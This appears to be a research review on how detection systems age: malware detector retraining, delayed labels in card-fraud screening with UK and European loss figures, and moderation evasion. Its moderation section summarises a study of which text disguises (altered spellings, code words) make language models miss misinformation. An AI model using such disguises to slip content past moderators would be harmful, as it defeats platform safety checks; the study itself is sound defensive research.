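*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared frozen and updated detectors on five sets of dated files. The table gives average F1 scores for one method, XGBoost, which also combines decision trees. The middle column gives the scores when the detector was updated using its own guesses at the new files' labels, and the last column gives the scores when it was retrained monthly with the true labels.

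| Files and test period | Never updated | Updated with guessed labels | Updated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, mid-2020 to 2021 | 0.449 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android, mid-2013 to 2018 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows, six months of 2020 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows, eleven months of 2018 | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF, six weeks of 2012 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

Retraining made a large difference for Android and very little for Windows. In the first Android set, even a detector retrained each month on every true label missed 41% of the malware. That set contained only 822 malicious apps over 18 months, so the detector had few new examples to learn from.

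Even for one type of file, the gain from retraining depends heavily on how researchers build the test. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, used the same collection of Windows files as the table's fourth row, but included files from 2017 as well as 2018. Their frozen detector scored 0.66, and full retraining raised this to 0.91. They used a different method and a stricter limit on false alarms, and they point out that the people who assembled the collection chose files differently in the two years. That change would lower a frozen detector's score even if malware authors had done nothing new.

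### How many new labels a detector needs

True labels take a lot of work to obtain because analysts may have to inspect a file by hand. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day. At that rate, labelling all 71,988 new apps in their two-year test would take about 900 days. They therefore also tried active learning, in which analysts label only the files that the detector classifies with the least confidence.

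| Apps labelled over two years | Days of work at 80 a day | DREBIN's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.708 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.796 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.818 |

The first 1% of the labels gave more than half of the possible gain, and 10% gave about 90%. Minnei and colleagues found similar results in more recent data. With labels for a well-chosen 10% of new files, their Android and Windows detectors did nearly as well as with full labelling, and one Android detector did slightly better. The choice of files mattered most when analysts could label only a few. Retraining the Android detectors on a random 1% of new apps made them slightly worse than not retraining them.

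Over longer periods, a fixed number of labels may not be enough. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) gave a detector 400 new labels a month, or about five days of work at the same rate. It scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, the year after its first training data, 0.87 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Frozen detectors that used the same features scored no more than 0.44 and 0.36 in the two later periods, so the updates helped a lot but didn't stop the decline. The apps came from the same archive as those in *LAMDA*, so a shortage of recent malware may have lowered the later scores here too.

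Teams can also save effort by retraining only when something has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared three policies in 400 experiments. Retraining only after a drift alarm was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. But alarms that track the error rate, like ADWIN's, are of limited use for malware because true labels usually arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes.

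### Guessing labels that arrive late

A detector can keep training in the meantime on its own high-confidence predictions, called pseudo-labels. This is risky because those predictions are least reliable when the files have changed most. If the detector misclassifies a new kind of malware as a harmless app, training on that label reinforces the error. When Minnei and colleagues used pseudo-labels alone, their detectors did worse than without retraining. On Windows files, F1 fell from 0.66 without retraining to 0.60 with pseudo-labels for a tenth of the new files, and to 0.56 or less with pseudo-labels for 60%.

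Alam and colleagues had more success by setting separate confidence thresholds for guesses of "malware" and "harmless". In their Android data, changes in malware made detectors less confident about it, while confidence about harmless apps fell less. Their method therefore accepts a guess of "malware" at lower confidence than a guess of "harmless". It also trains on blends of existing examples, which makes the detector less overconfident. The method achieved about half of the gain that true labels would have given on one of the table's two Android datasets, and about a third on the other.

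A few true labels helped more than pseudo-labels. In separately tuned tests on the first Android set, Alam and colleagues gave a detector 50 true labels a month. It scored 0.63 when they picked the apps to label at random and 0.81 when they picked those with the least certain predictions. Adding pseudo-labels raised the 0.81 score by only 0.004.

As Awad and Sengar (2026) explain in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tests of learning from a data stream usually assume that each label arrives right after the prediction. Awad and Sengar delayed the labels in twelve streams and let the model revise its earlier predictions before the labels arrived. Where the data were drifting, the revisions recovered accuracy lost to the delay, because labels for other cases had updated the model in the meantime. How much this helps depends on whether a late answer is still useful. An antivirus program can scan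 a file again next week and delete it, but a bank may not be able to recall a payment.

### Ageing without opponents

Models also perform worse over time where nobody is trying to fool them. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested models on yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research papers, all labelled by date. The models performed about 20% worse on average on data from after the training period, and methods designed to cope with changing data did little to help. *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four standard types of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and found that quality declined with time since training in 91% of cases.

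These figures aren't directly comparable with F1 scores for malware, but they show that a model can lose a lot of accuracy without an adversary. The Windows results show that detectors can also hold up well for months against people who want to evade them. Whether a domain has opponents is therefore a poor guide to how fast its models age. It probably matters more whether the world, or an opponent, changes the features the model relies on.

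This may be why broader models sometimes last longer. Kamol and colleagues gave some detectors three views of each app: its declared features and code, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its function calls. For apps from 2018 to 2025, the best combination of views scored 0.48 and the best single view scored 0.36. For 2016 and 2017, the gap was only 0.46 to 0.44. The views also diverged more over time, so combining them reduced the effects of ageing without removing the cause.

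In an early test, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) trained language models on text up to a cutoff date and measured how well they predicted later text. The models did worse as the text got further from the cutoff. Larger models had the same problem, although continued updating helped. Those models were tiny by current standards. Many systems can now also search for recent information, which helps with facts that have changed but not necessarily with a new kind of deception that nobody has described yet.

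### How teams decide when to retrain

In practice, teams seem to set their retraining schedules by intuition. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The engineers retrained some models every hour and others only every few months, and schedules differed between models within the same organisation. None described a scientific procedure for choosing the interval.

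Eighteen interviews can't show what is typical, but they suggest that many teams don't know how fast their own models age. Such a team may retrain every night without needing to, or retrain only every quarter and accept errors it could easily avoid. It could find out by training a model on its older records and scoring it on newer ones, which would take little work where the labels already exist.

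### Malware aimed at other detectors

In these studies, malware authors were responding to the products in use at the time, not to the frozen detector. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their malware to public scanning tools before release. If people had relied on the frozen detector, malware authors would have had a reason to look for its weaknesses, and its performance might have declined faster.

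The way researchers label files may also make ageing look milder. The Android studies typically count an app as malware if at least four commercial scanners flag it and as harmless if none do, and they leave out apps flagged by only one to three. In the original *TESSERACT* data, those uncertain cases made up about 13% of the archive. Malware that fooled every scanner would count as harmless, so detecting it would count as a false alarm.

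Scanners also revise their verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that verdicts become stable after about a year, and they chose data old enough for the verdicts to have settled. This makes the scores more reliable, but the detectors were retrained on verdicts that a real team might not have had for months. The reported gains from monthly retraining are therefore probably too high.

A falling score also doesn't prove that opponents caused the fall. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had, especially in the structure of their code, probably because Android and the tools for writing apps had changed. Those changes alone could make a detector less accurate. In *LAMDA*, missed malware accounted for nearly all of the new errors, which is more consistent with evasion, but malware authors also use the new tools, so their code may have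 changed for the same reason.

Resistance to deliberate attack has to be tested separately. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) took a detector designed to adapt to drift with few labels and tested it on inputs altered to fool it. The detector was vulnerable to these attacks despite its ability to adapt to ordinary change. Further training on altered examples helped against the kind of attack used in that training but not against a different kind, and some of the retrained versions missed far more ordinary malware.

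## Records of deployed systems in payment fraud

A company that screens payments can't label every payment, because it never finds out what would have happened to the ones it blocked, whereas researchers who test malware detectors can usually get a label for every file eventually. However, banks publish yearly totals of what fraudsters stole despite the systems in use, which no test on old data can provide.

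### How a payment becomes a training example

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one that a payments company used every day. When someone pays by card, automatic checks first confirm details such as the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Blocking rules written by investigators then reject payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The company authorises the rest but keeps examining them.

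The system next adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of recent purchases. A second set of handwritten rules gives each payment a score. One rule might give 0.95 out of 1 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A statistical model trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. The riskiest payments go to investigators, who phone the cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine.

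Investigators can check only a small fraction of payments. For the others, the company waits to see whether the cardholder disputes the payment. If nobody does within a set time, such as a month, the company labels it genuine. A fraud that both the system and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

Investigators can write a new rule as soon as they spot a new trick, but the model can't learn the trick until there are enough labelled examples. The company typically retrained the model once a day.

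### Labels that arrive late

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied over 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators checked 100 cards a day and that labels for all other payments arrived a week late. A model trained on every payment from the latest week, which no real company could label in time, did better than one trained on payments from about the same number of days a week earlier.

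The investigators' labels are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious, while the delayed labels are old but cover nearly all payments. Because the old labels would far outnumber the recent ones if the two were mixed, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each and averaged their predictions. To test how well this coped with sudden change, they joined pairs of months that weren't consecutive. After the jump between months, the share of checked cards that had suffered fraud fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with delayed labels alone.

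They also tried a longer delay of 15 days while extending the period covered by the investigators' labels from 15 to 30 days. The combined method did better than before, so the extra feedback more than made up for the longer delay. This suggests that a company can recover some of the performance it loses to delay by hiring more investigators, though it has to keep paying them.

Delays are often much longer than a week. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat said that the payments company Stripe waited 60 days for disputes to come in. A model that Stripe deployed at the end of December had learned from payments up to September and was checked on October payments, which were already two months old. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, adds that banks must validate a new model before they use it, so the gap between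 suspecting a problem and confirming it can exceed six months. *When to Retrain* points out that the old model keeps making decisions until its replacement is ready, and that under steady drift each extra day adds about the same amount of error.

### Payments that never get a label

Manapat recounted that when Stripe retrained its fraud model after a year of using the previous one, the new model did much worse, first in validation and then in use, although the features, method and amount of data were the same. The old model had blocked the payments it scored as most suspicious, so the new model's training data didn't show whether those payments were fraudulent. People often attribute such drops to fraudsters adapting, which Manapat said does happen but wasn't the reason for a drop this large.

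Stripe's lessons about obvious fraud were still true, but the company had stopped collecting the examples needed to teach them to the next model. This problem is easy to mistake for experience going out of date, but retraining more often on the same incomplete data would not have solved it.

Stripe's remedy was to let a small random share of suspicious payments through. Manapat gave an example with a million payments, of which the model scores 100,000 above the cutoff for blocking. The company allows 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 payments above the cutoff, so about 80,000 of the payments above it are fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below the cutoff. The model catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. When training the next model, the company gives each of the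 5,000 allowed payments a weight of 20.

It costs less to let through many payments just above the cutoff, where the model is unsure, and very few with the highest scores. Manapat compared this to a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud that the company allows on purpose. But if the company lets through only one in 10,000 of the most suspicious payments, each one it lets through has a weight of 10,000, so a single one entering or leaving the period under review can sharply change the model's measured performance.

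Fraudsters complicate the calculation further by trying the same card several times in a row. If the company randomly chose whether to allow or block each attempt separately, it would count one person's repeated attempts as independent evidence. Manapat therefore recommended allowing or blocking the whole checkout session.

A bank that must test its own rule faces this bandit problem, and the expense recurs as long as fraud keeps changing. Insurers face a harder version because they may never learn that a claim was false unless they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had ruled out asking investigators to check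 payments just because they would be informative, since each such check would leave a riskier payment unchecked.

Some researchers try to avoid the expense by estimating the missing outcomes. At eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the scoring formula for training a fraud-blocking system (*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*). For payments with known outcomes, the formula rewards correct decisions. For blocked payments, it compares the newest risk model's score with the older scores that led to the block. This makes it possible to reassess old decisions without letting any fraud through, but the evidence about those payments is another model's score, which may be wrong in the same way.

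### Monitoring without labels

While waiting for labels, a fraud team can monitor payments for changes in the typical amount, country or device, which may mean the model is receiving new kinds of payments. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a study from American Express, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out that this monitoring misses fraud shifting from some payments to others if the payments look the same overall.

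Solozobov tested a combination of monitors on about 590,000 online payments, adding artificial changes to the data and hiding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected changes to the payments' features in every period tested, but missed changes that affected only which payments were fraudulent. In a companion study of 1.37 million loans, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) found that changing only the labels had exactly zero effect on all four monitors. This result was inevitable because the monitors don't use labels.

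Few real fraudsters imitate their victims perfectly, but if only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, then even a change in every fraudster's behaviour would alter only 0.2% of the payments a monitor checks. Christmas shopping changes far more of them, so a monitor sensitive enough to detect the fraudsters would raise many false alarms about ordinary customers. The team could limit monitoring to payments with high risk scores, but a fraudster who imitates customers well gets a low score.

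Label-free monitoring can detect some changes early, but it can't confirm that a model still works. To confirm that, a team has to ask investigators to check transactions, approve some transactions at random and track the outcomes, or wait for labels to arrive.

### Ten years of British card fraud

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from the members of UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body. Losses are totals before banks recover any money, and a case is one card or account on which somebody lost money.

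| Fraud on UK-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618.1m | £594.9m | −4% |
| Cases | 1.82m | 3.78m | +107% |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 | −54% |
| Fraud prevented | £986.0m | £1,333.3m | +35% |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p | −32% |

UK Finance prints the last row as a "fraud to turnover ratio" of 0.084 and 0.057 without a unit. It must be a percentage, because losses of £594.9 million would then correspond to about £1.04 trillion of card spending. If 0.057 were a plain fraction, spending would be only about £10 billion, far too little for the whole country. (The ratios for 2017 to 2019 don't fit the losses well. The lowest of the three is for 2018, when losses peaked, so comparisons involving those years are unreliable.)

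Losses per pound spent fell for two reasons. Attempted fraud, counting both what succeeded and what banks prevented, rose by 20% while card spending rose by about 42%. The share of attempted fraud that got through also fell, from 39% to 31%. This share is less certain because banks often can't confirm that a payment they blocked was fraudulent, and repeated attempts on the same card may each add to the prevented total.

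Most of the improvement came by 2022, when the ratio had fallen to 0.060, and it has stayed between 0.057 and 0.060 since. The number of cases rose by over a million between 2023 and 2025. Banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, but someone still has to report each case and replace the card, so the burden on customers has grown even though the average loss has halved.

### From stolen cards to scams

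Card fraud is mostly unauthorised, meaning someone other than the account holder makes the payment. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money. In 2025, losses from all kinds of unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million.

The type of scam has changed too. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim tries to pay someone legitimate but sends the money to a criminal, for example after receiving false bank details for a solicitor. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended person for something that doesn't exist, such as a holiday rental or an investment fund. The table totals UK Finance's figures for each type, in millions of pounds.

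| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 784 | 730 | 727 | 709 | 744 | 703 |
| Redirected payments | 220 | 284 | 241 | 198 | 160 | 139 |
| Malicious payees | 201 | 299 | 245 | 262 | 324 | 437 |
| Total | 1,205 | 1,314 | 1,212 | 1,168 | 1,228 | 1,280 |

Redirected payments fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Against this kind of fraud, banks can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, and warn customers who seem to be moving money to a "safe account". These measures help much less when the victim trusts the payee. Investment scams, which took £221.5 million in 2025, often begin with small payments that look normal. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments each on average.

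These scams also have the longest feedback delays. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier. A bank may be able to train its detector on this year's investment scams only after the criminals have changed their methods.

### European and global figures

A joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank found that fraud in the European Economic Area stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024. Total losses rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024. The fraud rate could still have risen, because any figure between 0.0015% and 0.0025% rounds to 0.002%. The rate is much lower than Britain's card fraud rate mainly because it covers all payments, including very large transfers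 between businesses.

In 2024, European fraud losses rose by 29% on cards and by 16% on bank transfers. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

The trade publication Nilson Report tracks worldwide card fraud in a series that goes back to 2000. Its *Card Fraud Losses Dip to $28.58 Billion in 2020* (2021) gives fraud losses of 6.78 cents per $100 of card volume in 2019 and 6.81 cents in 2020. Its *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* (2024) gives 6.81 cents for 2022 and 6.58 cents for 2023, when losses reached $33.83 billion. Later editions can revise the figures for earlier years, and a revision could easily erase changes this small. The 2023 rate is still consistent with the card volume of $51.428 trillion that Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2025) gives for that year.

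### Standoff, progress or displacement

These numbers may reflect a standoff in which defenders and criminals both keep improving and neither gains an advantage. The global rate from 2019 to 2023 and the British card rate since 2022 fit this reading well. If it is right, banks keep spending money just to hold the fraud rate steady. However, we can't infer from a flat rate what would happen if they stopped. Fraud might surge as old tricks started working again, or rise only a little if most of the protection came from chips and passcodes.

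The longer British series looks more like slow progress. Losses per pound spent fell by about 4% a year on average between 2016 and 2025. Criminals also had to commit fraud on twice as many cards to steal slightly less money, which suggests that card fraud became harder.

But criminals who find card fraud harder may turn to scams, and if there is such displacement, the card figures alone would overstate the progress. In 2025 unauthorised losses fell by £41 million while scam losses rose by £92 million. The two also moved in opposite directions in 2021, but in the same direction in 2022, 2023 and 2024. If criminals were simply moving from one to the other, we would expect scams to rise more consistently when unauthorised fraud fell. Europe's figures for 2024 don't fit a simple move away from cards either, since card losses grew faster than losses on transfers.

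Displacement between kinds of scam is more plausible. Losses from redirected payments have fallen every year since 2021, and losses from malicious payees have risen every year since 2022. But between 2023 and 2025, losses from malicious payees grew by £176 million, while losses from redirected payments fell by only £59 million. Unless criminals who switched began stealing far more than before, something besides displacement must have made scams more profitable or more common.

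We can make a rough allowance for displacement by adding scam losses to unauthorised fraud losses and dividing the total by card spending. By this measure, British losses fell from 15.8p per £100 in 2021 to 12.3p in 2023, and were still 12.3p in 2025. People send most scam payments by bank transfer, so card spending is only a stand-in for overall growth in payments, and 2021 was an unusually bad year. But the calculation suggests that displacement did not cancel all of the earlier progress, and that progress stalled after 2023.

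UK Finance has no comparable scam figures from before 2020, so criminals switching to scams might explain more of the earlier fall in card fraud than we can see. Money stolen through channels that banks don't report on is also missing from the figures.

### How much of this was AI?

Chips reduce card fraud without learning from data. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card, and UK Finance attributes the long decline of this fraud since 2008 to the spread of chips. Between 2016 and 2025, losses from counterfeit cards fell by £32 million, while total card losses fell by £23 million. Excluding counterfeit cards, losses rose slightly. Losses per pound spent still fell by 28%, compared with 32% when counterfeit cards are included, so chips explain little of that improvement.

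The lesson that chips protect against counterfeit cards has also lasted, and chips don't need nightly retraining. Criminals still copy magnetic stripes, but they mostly have to use the fake cards in countries that haven't finished adopting chips.

Strong customer authentication, which Europe required from 2020, makes customers prove who they are in more than one way, for example with a password and a one-time code. The European Banking Authority credits it with reducing fraud, especially on cards. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule doesn't apply, though some of that gap may be because such payments are riskier anyway. Criminals have also found ways round the rule, by using payments that are exempt from it or by persuading customers to hand over their codes. UK Finance says that one-time codes still lowered the average loss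 per case, which suggests that the defence kept some of its value after criminals adapted.

Reimbursement law mainly changes who bears the loss. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund many scam victims, and UK Finance reports that victims got back 61% of authorised losses in 2025. The loss figures are totals before any refund. The law could still raise or lower recorded losses, because it gives banks a stronger reason to prevent scams but may also encourage more victims to report them.

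National totals can't isolate AI's own contribution because large payment firms already used statistical fraud models before 2016, so there is no period without AI to compare with. Differences between banks don't settle the question either. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026), a survey of regional and community banks and credit unions, found that they had adopted similar kinds of technology, including AI, but still differed in how much they spent and lost.

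Fraud rates also differ by country. According to the Nilson Report, cards issued in the United States lost about 11 cents per $100 to fraud in 2023, roughly twice the rate UK Finance gives for British cards. The two organisations may count losses differently. American banks can also buy much the same software as British ones, so much of the gap probably has causes other than software.

The most direct evidence is Stripe's account of its own product, reported by WhiteSight, a financial technology newsletter. Stripe used a model trained on tens of billions of payments to detect card testing, in which criminals make thousands of small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. Older models had caught 59% of these attacks on Stripe's largest customers, and the new one caught 97% without rejecting more genuine payments. If the figures are right, a better method can achieve in one step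 what years of retraining the old one did not. But card testing then fell by 80% on Stripe while it rose across the industry, so some of the criminals may have moved to Stripe's competitors. Any gain from such a move could shrink once those competitors catch up and are no longer easier targets.

### AI on the other side

Criminals use AI too. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, describe convincing AI-written impersonation scams and fake video that gets past identity checks for new accounts. In BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions, scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025. Criminals relied less on malicious software and remote control of victims' computers, and more on persuasion. The companies expect AI agents to add to the problem. They don't estimate how much of the rise AI caused, and they have a commercial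 interest in banks worrying about fraud.

*AI Fights Back*, a PYMNTS survey published in October 2026, found that AI-written impersonation emails were the AI fraud tactic businesses encountered most. Yet 57% of companies used no AI to detect fraud in payments to suppliers. Firms that used several AI tools reported stopping more fraud before money left their accounts, though these firms may also be more careful in other ways.

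British losses haven't risen in the types of fraud where these warnings would first lead us to expect it. In 2025, losses from false invoices fell by 4% and losses from messages from fake chief executives fell by 53%, although better writing should directly help both scams. Scams that began by email fell from 12% of authorised losses in 2022 to 7% in 2025. Losses on card accounts that criminals opened in someone else's name fell by 17% in 2025, despite the use of fake video. AI may have made the attempts more numerous or more convincing, but other changes, including better defences, more than offset any such effect.

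AI could be doing more damage in investment scams, where criminals have to find victims through online adverts and keep their trust for months. Losses from these scams rose by 40% in 2025. Because victims take so long to realise they have lost their money, many scams that used the AI of 2025 and 2026 won't appear in the figures for years.

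## Records of deployed systems in content moderation

Banks usually find out eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, but whether a social media post is allowed depends on rules that the platform can rewrite. Lessons about content moderation, the work of finding and acting on posts that break those rules, can therefore expire when users change what they post or when the platform changes its rules.

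### From word lists to language models

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces automated moderation back to two simple tools. Keyword filters search posts for banned words. Hash matching turns each uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of files that moderators have already banned. Both tools are good at finding exact matches, but a misspelled word or a slightly edited copy can get past them. Old entries on the lists stay correct, but the lists cover less of what people post as users switch to altered versions.

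Platforms then began to train classifiers on posts that people had labelled. Early ones learned which words have similar meanings, so they could catch a reworded insult. Later ones took the whole sentence into account, which helped with sarcasm and some coded language. But a classifier learns the language of the period its examples come from. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms over time, cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long after their training data. Classifiers also learn one version of the rules. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) notes that a single model trained to go straight from posts to policy labels has to be retrained for every new policy.

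Large language models can read the rules as text. Their training data also includes most common misspellings and slang, so many old tricks no longer work on them. They are worse at recognizing meanings that arose after their training or that only a small group knows.

### Ways around a filter

To evade moderation, users can misspell a word, give an innocent word a second meaning, edit a banned picture or video, or split a message into harmless-looking parts. They can also use images and sound instead of text. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes videos in which the picture, the song and the caption are each harmless but together promote disordered eating.

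These references change with popular culture. Shaveet and colleagues report that images of Korean pop stars were less often associated with such videos before the early 2020s and have since become common. A platform can't block pictures of pop stars without removing a huge number of innocent posts, so knowing this is less useful than knowing a new word to ban.

Users can also move to a platform with weaker moderation. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) found hashtags that openly promoted anorexia on Twitter but not on TikTok, where moderation was stricter. This difference is consistent with users moving to Twitter, but it doesn't show that anyone did. TikTok users may have been posting similar material under less obvious names.

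### Disguise and comprehension

A disguised message is useless if its audience can't understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this as a formula. The evader chooses the amount of disguise that maximises *U* × (1 − *D*), where *U* is the share of readers who understand the message and *D* is the probability that the platform detects it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

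| Disguise | Readers who understand | Posts the platform catches | Readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Light | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Heavy | 30% | 10% | 27% |

The evader does best with a light disguise, which reaches 40% of readers. If the platform learns to catch 90% of lightly disguised posts, the evader switches to the heavy disguise, which reaches 27%. The platform's gain lasts as long as readers find the heavy disguise confusing. If 80% of readers come to understand it, the evader reaches 72% until the platform learns to catch it.

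Fillies and colleagues tested the tradeoff with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They disguised up to five words in each sentence, starting with those that mattered most for detection, using seven strategies such as altered spellings, code words and emojis. They then tested seven language models on the resulting 700 items, checking whether the models could identify each item as misinformation and, in a separate task, recover the original words.

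More disguise significantly reduced detection in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding in 33. With code words, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini missed half of the misinformation once about 2.7 words per sentence had changed, but its success at recovering the original words fell below half after only 0.85 changes. Unfamiliar code words would therefore have kept the model from understanding a message well before they kept it from detecting the misinformation. Simple character swaps did little to prevent either detection or understanding.

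One kind of altered spelling worked better for evaders. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok missed half of the misinformation after three to four changes, but could still recover most of the original words after five changes. This suggests that a platform could defend itself by having a model restore the text before judging it.

The readers in this study were models rather than people. They had to recover almost the exact wording and had no chance to learn the codes. The results are therefore most relevant to the first time a stranger sees a disguise, and Fillies and colleagues expect groups with more shared background to tolerate more disguise. The detection results are also hard to interpret, because a false claim whose key words have changed may no longer be false if read literally.

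### Whether the constraint limits the contest

An audience can learn a code gradually. In April 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) studied 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that used 17 of the original hashtags or any of 672 altered versions. It measured each alteration by its edit distance, the number of characters that have to be added, removed or replaced to turn the original spelling into the altered one.

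For more than two years after Instagram's April 2012 ban, altered spellings became more common and moved further from the originals. About 52% of the Instagram posts contained one, compared with 15% of similar posts on Twitter, which had no ban and saw no significant change after that date. This comparison is good evidence that the ban caused the change on Instagram.

The more distant spellings didn't seem to put readers off, as posts that used them received slightly more likes. However, edit distance overstates how hard these tags were to read. Many of the most distant ones only added digits, underscores or repeated letters, which readers can easily ignore and a filter can learn to ignore.

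Newcomers used the most extreme spellings and shifted toward standard ones the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest that some newcomers may have been users who opened new accounts after being banned. If so, the ban led the same people to disguise their posts more heavily.

The need to be understood therefore seems to limit how much a code can change in one step, but not over several years. The limit is tighter for people who need to reach strangers, such as scammers and propagandists. Their codes have to be easy enough for newcomers to learn, so a moderator who joins the audience can learn them too. A closed group can teach its members in private and keep a code for longer.

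### How long coded terms last

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, compared the frequent terms on Chinese web pages in six yearly snapshots from 2021 to 2026. Terms associated with gambling and adult content were replaced faster than those associated with ordinary content, video games or online video. Some lasted the whole period, such as a general word for casinos. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of keywords can quickly become outdated.

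Yearly snapshots can't show whether a term lasted two weeks or ten months. Many of the short-lived terms were names of websites or brands, which can disappear because a site closes. The sample covered only 1% of the pages, so a fairly rare term could drop out of the data while people were still using it.

Tests of hate speech detection are also easy to misread. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. This fall does not show that the model aged rapidly, because its training data ran until October 2023, after all the posts were written.

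The share of hateful posts in the test data also fell, from about half to under a third, judging by the scores of a model that labelled practically everything harmless. As with malware, this lowers F1 even if the detector is just as good. Working backwards from GPT-4o's scores, we estimate that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of harmless posts. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from the smaller share of hateful posts.

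New words caused some errors. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined one that kept the meaning the same. This changed GPT-4o's verdict 9% of the time, although nobody had invented these words to evade moderation.

None of these studies measures how long a coded term survives once a platform starts blocking it. Academic research may also be too slow to help with the shortest-lived terms. Shaveet and colleagues note that a study of such content can take more than one or two years from conception to publication. They propose a continually updated collection of videos, labelled by clinicians together with people who see this material in their own feeds.

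### Roblox chats

Roblox, a gaming platform with many users under 18, filters chat messages before they appear and replaces blocked text with hash signs. Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about 2 million public chat messages from 105,214 users in four popular games in 2024 and 2025. The filter had masked all or part of about 4% of the messages.

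Kaushik and colleagues used a language model to pick out conversations that might be unsafe. They read 440 of those it flagged and judged 322 to be unsafe, including bullying, threats and attempts to groom children. In an earlier test the model had found only 71% of unsafe conversations, so the filter had probably missed more unsafe conversations than this search found.

They then followed 94 users whose messages the filter had often masked, reading 12,612 messages. After the filter blocked a message, these users reworded it, changed the spelling, used a code word or split it across several lines. Some tried one version after another until one got through.

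The hash signs appear immediately, so a user learns within seconds that an attempt to evade the filter has failed. Roblox may not learn that a later attempt succeeded until somebody reports or reviews it, so it gets feedback much later than the user does.

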